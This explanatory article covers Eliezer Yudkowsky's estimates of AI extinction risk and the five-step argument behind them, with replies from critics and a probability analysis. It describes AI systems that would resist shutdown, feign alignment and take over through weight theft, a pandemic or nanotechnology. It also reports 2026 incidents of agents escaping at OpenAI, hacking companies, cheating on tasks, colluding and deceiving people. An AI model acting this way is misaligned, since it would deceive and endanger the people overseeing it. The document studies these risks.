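# Eliezer Yudkowsky's estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI

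## What Yudkowsky has said and where the figure comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and AI researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. For about two decades he has argued that building powerful AI is likely to end in disaster, and in recent years he has said that the disaster would kill everyone. Journalists and reference works usually put his estimate of the probability of extinction at "above 95%" or "about 99%".

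Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. A superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers intend, including in situations it wasn't trained on. The first critical try is the first time anyone runs a system that could kill everyone if its alignment had failed, leaving no chance to correct the mistake.

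A person's p(doom) is their stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable, permanent catastrophe, though people define it differently. The term seems to go back to a 2009 comment on LessWrong, the web forum Yudkowsky founded, and it spread in 2023 after OpenAI released GPT-4. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 14.4% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within a hundred years.

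### The statements in order

In early September 2021 Yudkowsky held an online chat with a group of invitees, most of them anonymous, and MIRI published the log that November as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. One participant asked how he would reassign the field's researchers if he could. He answered that he didn't know, and that he saw no way out "through hard work alone". In its index to that season's conversations, MIRI wrote that the situation looked "incredibly grim" to him because the field had made almost no progress on alignment and he had no promising idea for changing that. He thought success would take a "miracle", by which he meant a favourable surprise that breaks his model of the problem. He gave no probability or date.

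On 1 April 2022, he posted "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on LessWrong. He called survival "unattainable" and proposed that people aim to help humanity die with "slightly more dignity". He wrote that doubling humanity's chances "will only take them from 0% to 0%". The post's only moderate figure for survival refers to the past. He recalled that he had worked hardest when the chance "seemed more around the 50% range". Again, he did not say by what year he expected extinction.

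The fullest statement of his case followed on 5 June 2022 in *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. The preamble matters more for the estimate than the list does, because it defines his claim. He would accept a powerful AGI with a "less than fifty percent" chance of killing more than a billion people, and he doesn't ask for a proof of safety or an AI that shares human values exactly. He objects that nobody is on course to bring the chance of killing everyone below near certainty with "the techniques we actually have". He thinks practically all of the difficulty lies in getting to "less than roughly certain to kill everybody", and that anyone who got that far could probably reach a risk under 5% with slightly more effort. This leaves little room for a middling estimate such as 40%.

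He also qualifies the claim in ways that quotations often omit. It applies only to the first critical try, on the current pathway or any other that people could easily switch to. He thinks alignment is possible. He expects that people would work it out given a hundred years and unlimited retries, and he guesses that they could build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a century in the future.

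Most people outside the field first encountered these views in 2023. On 20 February the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless released *We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), in which he told the hosts that "we are hearing the last winds start to blow". *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A* records the host Ryan Sean Adams quoting to him the line "We've given up hope, but not the fight". Adams thought the line, which is not Yudkowsky's, came from an executive director of MIRI. Long interviews with the podcasters Lex Fridman and Dwarkesh Patel followed in the spring. In the notes to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Patel wrote that he had spent four hours looking for reasons why AI might not kill everyone while Yudkowsky explained why he was wrong, but Patel still thought doom was unlikely.

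Yudkowsky's most quoted sentence of 2023 comes from an essay that TIME published on 29 March. As Business Insider quoted it, he and many other researchers expect that "the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI ...". In the next sentence he says he means "the obvious thing that would happen", as opposed to some remote chance, which rules out reading "most likely" as 51%, or as even less if there are several possible results. He adds that surviving the creation of something much smarter than humans is possible in principle, given precision, preparation and new scientific insights.

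In February 2024 he reluctantly gave a rough time frame in an interview with Tom Lamont for the *Guardian*, which HOLO's *AI Researcher Anticipates Apocalypse in Five Years* (2024) quotes. If he were forced to give probabilities, he said, the remaining time "looks more like five years than 50 years", though it might be two or ten. The two-year mark passed in February 2026, and the five-year mark falls in early 2029. He said humanity had "a shred of a chance". MIRI's staff put it more mildly in their 2024 strategy update, writing that rushing ahead "will very likely cause human extinction".

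In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In its central sentence, which gives no percentage, they write that if any company or group builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and a level of understanding similar to today's, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die."

### How far the April 2022 post was a joke

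Yudkowsky published "Death With Dignity" on April Fool's Day, so readers can take it seriously or as a joke, and he played on this. In the post's sixth and last imagined question, a reader asks whether it is all an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky answers "Why, of course!" and then tells the reader to decide which world to live in by working out what is true.

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, addressed this in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares both read and endorsed. He wrote that only the title and the answer to the sixth question were jokes, the title because a belief about the odds isn't a strategy. He described the rest as an honest account of Yudkowsky's views, with "0%" being loose talk of the kind found in all his posts. Yudkowsky can't have meant the figure literally, because he proposed measuring dignity by changes in the log-odds of survival (the logarithm of the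 ratio between the chance of surviving and the chance of not surviving), and log-odds are undefined when the chance is exactly zero.

Bensinger also denied that everyone on MIRI's research team put humanity's chances below 5%, and cited five answers from a survey he had run in May 2021: 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. The question asked for the probability that the future ends up worth "drastically less than it could have been" because AI systems fail to do, or to optimize for, what their deployers "wanted/intended". That includes extinction, but also futures in which people survive and lose most of what they might have had. He sent the survey to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, 17 of them at MIRI, and 44 replied, with a median answer of 30% to this question. Only five respondents gave MIRI as their affiliation, and Bensinger warned that they might not be typical of its staff. He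 removed the names before releasing the data, so it doesn't show whether Yudkowsky answered.

### Where the percentages come from

The percentages that people quote for Yudkowsky are secondhand. "Above 95%" spread largely through Wikipedia, whose article on p(doom) lists ">95%" beside his name with no date. The footnote cites Fast Company's *P(doom) is AI’s latest apocalypse metric. Here’s how to calculate your score*, published on 7 December 2023. (Wikipedia gives the date as "2023-07-12", apparently with the day and month swapped.) In a list of several people's scores, Fast Company reports that Yudkowsky says his number is higher than 95, but it doesn't say when or where he said so, or whether he attached any conditions. He may well have said it, but the figure can't be traced further back than that article.

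The 99.5 percent figure comes from Kevin Roose, who opened a September 2025 *New York Times* profile by recalling that Yudkowsky, at their first meeting, told him there was a 99.5 percent chance that AI was going to kill him. This is the closest thing to a number from Yudkowsky himself, but it is a journalist's recollection of an undated remark with no conditions attached, and its precision to half a percentage point probably shouldn't be relied on.

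Others have inferred a number from what he writes. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in March 2023 that Yudkowsky "seems to think >90%". The research group AI Impacts lists *AGI Ruin* in a table of risk estimates as giving a probability of "~1" that AGI kills literally everyone. That is a fair summary of the preamble, where Yudkowsky writes of "probability roughly 1", but the entry leaves out the techniques, the pathway and the first critical try.

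He and his colleagues have rejected one figure outright. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in a video that Yudkowsky was 99.999% confident. A note in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the book's website, If Anyone Builds It, corrects this and calls 99.999% "an insane degree of confidence". These figures are all near 100%, but they leave very different chances of survival: one in ten at 90%, one in twenty at 95%, one in two hundred at 99.5% and one in a hundred thousand at 99.999%.

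Public interest in such numbers has continued to grow. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic in September 2026, after a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, drew millions of people's attention to the odds AI researchers give for catastrophe. Wikipedia's list gained several entries that autumn, but its entry for Yudkowsky was still the undated ">95%".

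### Why he objects to p(doom)

Yudkowsky would rather people stopped asking for such estimates. In a thread on X, which a LessWrong user reposted as *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he wrote that he had spent two decades telling people to stop trading their "AI timelines" at parties, and that they had started trading p(doom) instead.

His first objection is that the number should depend on what people do. A single figure blends the chance of doom if governments carry on as they are with the chance if they shut the research down. The book's website adds that one person may have a high p(doom) because they think the world can't prevent the catastrophe, and another because they think it can but won't. If everyone assumes that a high number means the catastrophe can't be prevented, people will give up, and the prediction may become self-fulfilling. The website calls the single number "defeatist"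 for this reason.

Two people who both say 80% may also have "wildly different models". They may disagree about which systems are dangerous, how those systems would kill people and what would stop them, and comparing their figures won't reveal this. Yudkowsky's other complaints are about stating a number. His own sense of the odds is rough, and he thinks forcing it into a figure may "do violence" to the thinking behind it. He also says most people lack the training in calibration (checking how often things they call 80% likely actually happen) that would make their answer meaningful, and that the number works socially like an astrological sign. He would rather ask people for the least demanding policy they think would prevent extinction.

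The LessWrong user Orthonormal objected that the p(doom) habit was a predictable result of the "Death With Dignity" post, with its talk of remote log-odds. Yudkowsky answered that the post was about changing the log-odds and "at no point tried to give an absolute number". That is true of its argument, but he also called survival unattainable and put it at 0%, however loosely, so readers could be expected to come away with a number. Another commenter thought it would be "crazy" to discuss the risk of AI takeover without ever giving a bottom-line estimate, particularly for someone with opinions as strong as Yudkowsky's. The suggested replacement is also unclear, because it doesn't specify whose policy is meant or how small the remaining risk must be before extinction counts as prevented.

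### A conditional claim and a forecast

His first objection affects how to read the book's title. "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" is a conditional estimate. It covers what would happen if someone built superintelligence with roughly present methods, but not how likely that is. A forecast of extinction requires multiplying this estimate by the chance that someone does build it that way, then adding whatever risk remains if nobody does.

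A person's p(doom) can differ widely from their estimate of the risk if superintelligence is built. Suppose someone who believes the book puts that conditional risk at 99% but thinks there is an even chance that governments will prevent superintelligence from being built. Leaving aside other routes to extinction, their p(doom) is about 50%. Someone who puts the conditional risk at only 60%, but is sure that superintelligence will be built, has a higher p(doom). Soares's numbers from 2021 show a smaller gap. He gave about 85% for AGI by 2070 and, in the list kept by AI Impacts, 77% for an existential catastrophe from advanced AI by the same year. The two questions define the technology a little differently, but dividing 77% by 85% suggests a risk of roughly 90% if AGI arrives in that period.

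In 2022 the distinction made little difference to Yudkowsky's outlook, because he expected the condition to come true. He wrote in the "Death With Dignity" post that even if the AI companies DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later, which comes close to an unconditional forecast. The book's sentence is conditional on someone building superintelligence, so a reader can accept it in full and still think that humanity will probably survive by not building it.

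The condition can also fail if AI techniques change. A commenter under the p(doom) thread pointed out that the builders of superintelligence will use the techniques of their time, not today's, so an estimate premised on present techniques may greatly overstate the real danger. Yudkowsky's wording partly allows for this, since "anything remotely like" current techniques covers a good deal of ordinary progress. It is unclear how much it covers, and this matters more the further AI methods move from those of 2022 or 2025.

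## Why he expects a superhuman AI to kill everyone

Yudkowsky's argument has five steps. AI can become far more capable than people, and could then overpower them. Current training methods don't give an AI the goal its developers intend. Good behaviour learned while a system is weak becomes unreliable once it is strong. The first failure at that level kills everyone, so nobody can learn from it. So many groups are competing to build AI that they won't all hold back. He set out most of this in the 43 points of *AGI Ruin*, and he and Soares reworked it for general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

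He takes two older ideas for granted. The orthogonality thesis holds that a mind of any intelligence can have almost any goal, so becoming smarter doesn't by itself make an AI kind. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of very different goals to require the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on and gathering resources. *The Problem*, MIRI's 2025 introduction to the subject, illustrates this with an AI whose only goal is to move a ball up a hill. A person in its way is an obstacle, just as a wall would be, and so is anyone who might switch it off. On this view, a superintelligence with the wrong goal would kill people without needing to hate them, because they could interfere with it or because it had other uses for the resources they need to live.

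### Overpowering humanity

Yudkowsky argues that AI can surpass humans without anyone better to learn from, though some people expect it to stall near the human level for that reason. His example is AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that surpassed everything people knew about Go after about a day of playing against itself. MIRI adds that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Giving an AI ten times the computing power can be as simple as connecting ten times as many chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limited the growth of the human brain.

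In his usual example of how such a system could kill everyone, the AI gets onto the internet, emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, and pays or persuades someone to mix the proteins in a beaker. The mixture forms a tiny factory that builds self-replicating machines the size of bacteria. These spread through the atmosphere, enter people's bloodstreams unnoticed and kill everyone at once. He presents this as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. In the book, an AI called Sable takes a longer route. It steals a copy of its own weights (the numbers that make up the model), starts a pandemic and improves itself into a superintelligence.

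In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book for Lawfare, Kraus (2025) objects that intelligence isn't the same as power. People could make many of the obstacles Sable gets past harder to overcome, with better security at AI companies and laboratories or with cheap AI monitors that read everything a stronger model writes. Inventing microscopic factories may also take slow physical experiments, however clever the inventor, and by then there could be billions of other capable AI agents that don't want a single system to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence would rely on simulation and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. They expect the other AI agents to cooperate with one another and leave people out.

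The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, agrees with much of this step. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he writes that if an incredibly powerful unaligned AI were running on a server farm, people would have very little chance of keeping control of their future. He disagrees more about what the world will look like before such an AI exists. He thinks that by the time any AI can build nanotechnology, earlier systems will either have killed people in "more boring ways" or have greatly advanced human research.

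### Training and the goal inside

Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI is "grown, not crafted". A large language model consists of billions of weights. To train the model, engineers run text through it, score the output and use gradient descent to adjust each weight so that the score improves slightly. They repeat this an enormous number of times until the model scores well, but nobody can tell what its aims are by inspecting the weights.

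One difficulty, which researchers call outer alignment, is choosing the right thing to score. People who rate an AI's answers make systematic errors, and an AI that learns to earn high ratings learns to exploit those errors. A strong enough system could get a perfect score by deceiving the raters or by seizing control of whatever produces the score. MIRI considers it a more fundamental difficulty to get any chosen goal into the system at all, which is called inner alignment. Many different goals would lead an AI to produce the same good outputs during training, so developers can't use a score based on outputs to distinguish between those goals.

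The argument also depends on AI having goals of some kind. Yudkowsky and Soares say the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win, whether or not it feels anything, because it defends its pieces and changes its plans when an opponent interferes. They expect training on long, difficult tasks to produce the same persistence in general-purpose systems.

Their main evidence that such goals go astray is human evolution. Natural selection in effect scores organisms on inclusive genetic fitness, the number of copies of their genes that reach later generations, including copies in their relatives. Selection kept whatever raised the score, but the people it produced want sex and sweet, fatty food rather than to spread their genes. Those things used to go along with a high score, so the difference hardly showed for most of human history. Then people became capable enough to invent contraception and ice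 cream, which let them get what they wanted without raising the score.

In the analogy, gradient descent corresponds to natural selection and the training score to fitness. An AI that developers train to be helpful might come to want something that merely accompanied high ratings, and a superintelligence might find ways to get it without helping anyone. Yudkowsky also thinks the timing matters. Human desires still served fitness well enough after the invention of farming, and stopped doing so only late, during a short burst of technological progress. A long record of good behaviour would therefore be weak evidence about what an AI will do once it has many more options.

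He thinks there is a deeper reason why abilities survive such a change better than goals do. If an AI has a false belief about the world, its predictions fail, and training corrects the belief. A goal that matches the score on every training case but not elsewhere never causes a failure that training could correct, so the AI may not pursue the intended goal in new situations.

Quintin Pope, also an alignment researcher, answered the evolution analogy in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), after watching the Bankless interview. Pope points out that evolution acts on the genome, which sets up the brain's learning process and reward sources. It doesn't write a person's values into the brain directly. The genome corresponds to an AI's training code, and the brain's connections, which store what a person has learned, correspond to the AI's weights. Gradient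 descent changes the weights themselves.

Pope therefore reads the ice cream example differently. Yudkowsky says evolution trained people in one environment and they misbehaved in another. Pope says a modern person is the product of a new round of training, in which their brain rewards them for eating ice cream and they learn to like it. If he is right, developers should avoid rewarding an AI for bad actions, though he admits this isn't easy when nobody knows exactly what a learned reward system rewards. He adds that selection had no way to make our ancestors value genetic fitness because they had no concept of it, whereas an AI that has read much of what people have written will have a concept of human values.

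Christiano prefers a comparison with animal breeding, where someone chooses the traits. He thinks that if people had been bred for friendliness and corrigibility (a willingness to accept correction or shutdown), they would quite likely have both across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly people kept running the breeding programme carefully, it might not break down until people's abilities were far beyond those of present humans.

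Yudkowsky anticipated such objections in *AGI Ruin*. He replied that human evolution is the only observed case of an outer optimization process producing a general intelligence, and that critics give more weight to examples that don't include one. MIRI concedes that deep learning searches less randomly than natural selection, but holds that both find crude solutions first and build on them. The evolutionary precedent is a reason to take the warning seriously, but a single case can't support much confidence, particularly when evolution and deep learning differ on the point in question. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticizes the book more broadly for offering parables and analogies where readers would expect evidence.

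Pope agrees with Yudkowsky that training on a score almost never produces a system that wants the score. Language models, he writes, predict text without wanting to. But they disagree about what training produces instead. Pope thinks a model picks up the tendencies its data demonstrate most often, and human writing is full of people acting on human values. Yudkowsky expects something alien that only appears to act on human values in familiar cases. Christiano's view is between theirs, since he accepts that a wide range of motives could produce good behaviour in training and that an AI learns how the world works more robustly than it learns to be nice.

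### From weak systems to strong ones

Developers have to train an AI where its mistakes are survivable, because they can't let it try to kill people and then penalize it. They have to hope that what it learned still holds where mistakes would be deadly. Yudkowsky thinks the change is too great for that, because a more intelligent system has options it never had before, such as permanently escaping its operators, and may think in ways that no earlier system did.

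Deception makes this worse, because at some level of ability an AI could start acting aligned to fool its operators. Yudkowsky guesses that this problem comes about midway through the order in which a superintelligence's alignment problems naturally appear, so around half of them would first show up after AI could hide them. Christiano answers that researchers can provoke and study deception early. He argues that if they fail to solve it, they lose anyway, and if they solve it, they can go on to study the other problems.

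Yudkowsky thinks it would be hard to build a corrigible AI, one that lets people fix its mistakes along the way, because "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead". An AI is less likely to achieve nearly any goal if people switch it off or replace that goal. He compares training an AI to accept shutdown with training a system that understands arithmetic to say that 222 plus 222 is 555. The system may learn the exception for the examples it sees, but its general grasp of arithmetic will work against the exception everywhere else. MIRI tried and failed to find a formula for an agent that would let people shut it down but wouldn't try to cause the shutdown itself. Yudkowsky considers the alternative, an AI that needs no correction because it wants exactly what humanity would want on reflection, even further out of reach on a first attempt.

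Christiano replies that MIRI's failure is weak evidence, because the world has put very little effort into the problem and MIRI couldn't have solved most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve. He also rejects the idea that AI will go from weak to strong in a single step. He argues that developers keep training their systems as abilities rise, so at each stage good behaviour only has to survive a small change. Pope similarly argues that new techniques for making AI more capable have usually worked alongside existing alignment techniques.

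Much therefore depends on how suddenly AI improves. Yudkowsky expects fast gains that break many safeguards at once. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The Problem* objected that MIRI relies on very fast progress past the human level for its conclusions without making a sound case for it. But steady progress so far doesn't rule out a jump later. One participant in the discussion of *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* describes gradual, predictable improvement that ends in a jump to superintelligence, because a system able to do research on its own would be hard to keep at that level.

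### No second try

Engineers usually learn from failure, but Yudkowsky argues that they won't be able to learn from failing at the first critical try with AI, and he attributes "practically all of the real lethality" to this. That try could come before the launch of a finished superintelligence, with any system smart enough to break out onto the internet and build something smarter than itself on hacked machines. Developers may therefore not know they have reached it.

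In the book, he and Soares compare the task with three kinds of engineering. A space probe's defects may appear only after launch, when nobody can reach it. A nuclear reactor can go out of control faster than its operators can react. Computer security has to withstand an intelligent opponent who looks for cases its designers missed. Pope thinks the security comparison is misleading because there is normally no opponent during training. A security system that worked only 99% of the time would be a disaster, but he thinks a method that produced decent values that often would nearly solve alignment. His argument holds only if the method instills those values before the system is capable of opposing it.

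Christiano agrees that people must get the critical try right but rejects the claim that they can't learn anything useful before it, and he accuses Yudkowsky of conflating the two. Yudkowsky did write that people can gather "all sorts of information beforehand" from weaker systems, so his considered position must be that the information won't carry over to stronger ones. He and Soares now say that an AI people can safely test is "operating under a different regime" from one that could kill them. Kraus replies that they never make clear why the difference should be so sharp. He suspects they have in mind something like the gap between chimpanzees and humans, and if AI crosses no such threshold, testing each generation before building the next could keep working.

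Kraus considers help from AI itself perhaps the best reason for optimism. Present systems could help align slightly stronger ones, which could help align the next generation. Christiano argued in 2022 that by the time AI could double the pace of AI research, it could also greatly speed up alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI able to solve alignment by itself would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people can't tell good proposals from bad ones. Christiano disputes the second point, arguing that in almost every field it is far easier to verify a solution than to find one. His argument is persuasive for a proof or a piece of code, but less so for a proposal whose flaws would appear only in a system too strong to test. Neither side has shown how much of alignment research depends on proposals of that kind.

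### Competitors

Yudkowsky argues that a careful developer can't prevent the catastrophe by declining to build the dangerous system, because within two years of the leading developer being able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. Chips are widespread and the methods keep improving, so restraint by the largest companies only delays the danger. Building an AI too weak to do harm doesn't help either, because it would also be too weak to stop anyone else.

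In *AGI Ruin* he concluded that the first group with AGI would have to use it for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to prevent anyone else from building an unaligned one. His example was destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI. He said he didn't advocate this and meant it only to indicate the power required. Christiano thinks the idea is misguided, because aligned AI could lower the danger in many smaller ways, such as speeding up safety research or demonstrating the risk convincingly. He also argues that a company powerful enough to impose such an act could dictate to governments, which would see it as a threat to their existence. He thought ordinary policy was unlikely to succeed, but had a much better chance than Yudkowsky gave humanity overall.

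The book also proposes a treaty to monitor advanced chips and halt research that could lead to superintelligence. Competition is therefore the one step in the book's argument that its authors hope to prove wrong. Kraus thinks they underestimate how the world will react before superintelligence arrives. In their story, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, as soon as its training ends, yet its makers do no real safety testing and no meaningful regulation exists. He called this lack of testing and regulation unrealistic for 2025, and even less plausible for a future in which AI is that capable.

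### What AI systems did in 2026

In September, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien gave their own account of the year in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026). They write that agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, soon reached the internet, and by July were hacking other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Swarms of agents worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. The agents debated, chose leaders and investigated their own mortality, and some sacrificed themselves. In their view, OpenAI came only "kinda-sorta clean" at the end of July, and in August the public learned things were much worse than the company's first announcements had implied.

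Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found the cooperation the most frightening part, and wrote in *Import AI 471* (2026) that it had made him much more worried about people losing a conflict with machines. The episode fits Yudkowsky's predictions that AI systems would seek resources and side with one another, and it counts against plans that rely on AI agents to police each other. It also fits Christiano's expectation that early systems would deal with each other by ordinary means, without inspecting one another's code as Yudkowsky had described. Everyone survived, so researchers could study what went wrong. *How prescient was the early AI safety community* (2026), which used Anthropic's Claude models to assess predictions made before 2015, reports a similarly split verdict, that Yudkowsky was "simultaneously the most wrong and the most prescient person in the room".

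Anthropic had a similar incident in July, though there the AI tricked people instead of hacking a company. By March Anthropic had found that its Mythos model could hack at the level of a nation state, and in April it announced Project Glasswing, which Yudkowsky and colleagues describe as an attempt to forestall a cybersecurity crisis. Yudkowsky's 2022 scenarios relied on AI that could break into computers and manipulate people, so the first step of his argument is easier to imagine now. But the agents at OpenAI didn't keep what they had gained. Over the summer, one group after another ended and a new one started from scratch, whereas the superintelligence he describes would defeat any attempt to remove it.

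The cheating fits the second step, the claim that training doesn't instil the intended goal, because the agents pursue success at a task by means their developers didn't want. But success at the task is still close to what training rewards, so cheating is weaker evidence for the alien purposes that the book predicts. It also doesn't show what a much more capable system would want.

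## How the argument is supposed to reach near certainty

A person can consider every step of this argument a serious possibility and still put the risk at about 20%, as Christiano did in 2022. The chances multiply, so five steps that each seem 72% likely have only a 19% chance of all being true. An estimate of 95% or 99% requires either extreme confidence in every step or a different way of dividing up the question.

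If doom requires five steps and each has a 90% chance, the probability of all five is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Each step would need a 99% chance for the total to reach 95%. If survival instead requires five things to go right, and each has a 50% chance, all five go right one time in 32, so the probability of doom is 97%. Whether someone lists the requirements for doom or for survival can therefore matter more than the probabilities they assign. Someone who assigns 50% to each of five requirements gets a 3% chance of doom if the requirements are for doom, and 97% if they are for survival.

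Both calculations assume that each figure is conditional on the steps before it. The figure for the third step, for example, has to be its probability if the first two have happened, which may differ a lot from how likely it looks today. Both also assume that every step on the list is necessary.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In *The Multiple-Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky argues that people who get a low probability by multiplying the chances of several stages usually set the conditional probabilities too low. His example is an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave each stage 50% and arrived at about 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had got through four stages, and prediction markets gave him a 74% chance of the nomination, whereas Silver's method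 implied 25% for the last two. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver estimated the later stages by picturing the candidate he expected in 2015, although a candidate who had got through the first four would be much stronger.

He describes two other errors. People avoid extreme probabilities, so anyone can drive an estimate towards zero by adding stages. They also overlook other routes to the same outcome. *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a similar complaint about a reviewer who estimated the risk at 10–20% and thought any one flaw in the book's story was enough to bring it that low. Breaking one chain of events doesn't remove most of the danger if others lead to the same outcome.

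Soares's own estimate fell when the argument was split into more steps. His *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* responds to a 2021 report by Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of a series of steps and got about a 5% chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070. He offered a three-step version and a six-step version. Soares's figures for the three steps came to 77%, and his quick figures for the six came to 69%, though he hadn't changed his mind about anything in between. He thought even 77% was a bit low. Carlsmith raised his own estimate to above 10% a year after his report, according to *Power-Seeking AI and Existential Risk*.

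Carlsmith replied that some arguments do have several separate requirements. He thinks the case for doom needs at least three claims: that AI of this kind arrives by 2070, that aligning it is hard, and that people fail and die as a result. Reasonable people can doubt each one for different reasons. Yudkowsky had called Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the odds that cryonics works an egregious case of the fallacy. Kaufman answered that his figures had been conditional all along. He also wanted to see more examples of people using the method, and to know whether it had helped them, before anyone called it a fallacy. A low product may come from conditional probabilities that were set too low, so it makes sense to recheck each one, but that possibility doesn't support 99% in particular.

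### Survival as the outcome that needs many successes

Soares puts the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90% because, he argues, survival requires many things to go right. There has to be a way to use an early AGI to prevent other groups from destroying the world, and a leading developer has to know about it. The developer needs enough time to align its system while competitors hold back. Researchers have to notice every lethal problem before it arrives, and managers have to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure.

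He gave Carlsmith a simpler illustration, using numbers he said weren't his own. Suppose that survival requires at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy alignment problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%). Someone trying to be modest about each of these would give humanity a 22.5% chance of survival. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the forecaster Eli Lifland makes the related complaint that Carlsmith's steps encourage people to ask how humanity might avoid a catastrophe, when it has to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

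Carlsmith answered that people might survive without having all three. They could manage with less than 20 years, or a mediocre research community could solve an easy version of the problem. If all three together guaranteed survival, and people also survived in a quarter of the cases where at least one was missing, the chance of survival would rise from 22.5% to about 42%.

A long list of ways to fail can mislead in the opposite direction from Silver's list. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that slightly overestimating the probability of each of many routes to disaster, then adding them up, gives a very large total. *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a dialogue between an invented pessimist and optimist, applies this worry to the first critical try. The pessimist supposes that two dozen things change between the last safe system and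 the first dangerous one, and says people won't get them all right at once. With a 95% chance on each, they would succeed 29% of the time, and to succeed 90% of the time they would need about 99.6% on each. The optimist replies that the same reasoning would have wrongly ruled out image generators, which have to solve problems that aren't independent, such as getting hands, birds and pleasing compositions right.

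Soares accepts that his requirements are correlated. A civilization competent enough to meet one of them would probably meet others, so adding requirements cannot lower the probability of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. He thinks that chance is small, citing the American government's handling of COVID-19. His confidence therefore depends much more on his judgement of institutions than on the length of his list, and other people could reasonably judge institutions differently.

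### A worked low estimate

The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book and estimated a 2.6% risk that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone. The estimate has five factors, each conditional on the ones before it.

| Step towards catastrophe | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People build superintelligent agents | 90% | 90% |
| Ordinary training leaves them catastrophically misaligned | 30% | 27% |
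| Better alignment methods fail too | 30% | 8.1% |
| No near-miss leads people to shut AI down | 40% | 3.2% |
| The AI is able to kill or disempower everyone | 80% | 2.6% |

The blogger considers even this risk intolerable, and estimates about an 8% chance that AI leads to extinction or permanent disempowerment in some other way. The two alignment steps matter most. If both were 60% instead of 30%, the result would be about 10%.

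Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that the review commits the multiple-stage fallacy even though its probabilities are conditional. One of its reasons for hope at the third step is that developers can direct an AI's drives through reinforcement learning, but that step applies only if this has already failed. Harms also thinks the 60% chance of a shutdown is far too high, because the AI has to do something frightening, people have to notice, and they then have to unite, win and keep the technology banned almost permanently. If each of those five things has an 80% chance, all five happen about a third of the time.

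He adds that much of the blogger's optimism doesn't contradict the book, because it rests on the chance that people ban superintelligence, as the book recommends. Leaving out the first step, in which people don't build the technology, and the fourth, in which they shut it down, gives a closer comparison with the book's conditional claim. The product of the other three is 7.2%, still far below 99%. Almost all of the remaining gap comes from the two alignment steps, so the disagreement is about how training works.

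### Log-odds and the logistic success curve

Yudkowsky prefers to measure progress in log-odds, where each doubling of the odds of survival adds one bit.

Christiano disagreed with most of the "Death With Dignity" post but liked this measure. In his example, he puts the risk at 20% and Yudkowsky puts it at 99%. A major breakthrough in alignment might lower Christiano's estimate to 10% and Yudkowsky's to 98%. For Christiano, the odds of survival rise from 4 to 1 to 9 to 1, a gain of about 1.2 bits. For Yudkowsky, they rise from 1 to 99 to 1 to 49, a gain of about 1.0 bits. Measured in bits, they nearly agree about how much the breakthrough helped, even though it removes ten percentage points of risk in Christiano's view and one in Yudkowsky's.

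The logistic success curve graphs this relationship, plotting the chance of success against the quality of the effort. It is shaped like a stretched S, nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Another commenter in the same discussion gave a simple model that produces it. In the model, alignment research has to be better than some threshold to succeed, luck spreads the possible results around an average, and better work raises that average. If the results follow a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped, each unit of improvement adds the same number of bits, wherever the threshold lies. Yudkowsky thinks humanity is far down the flat part at the bottom. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, says that humanity isn't stuck there and that every improvement helps.

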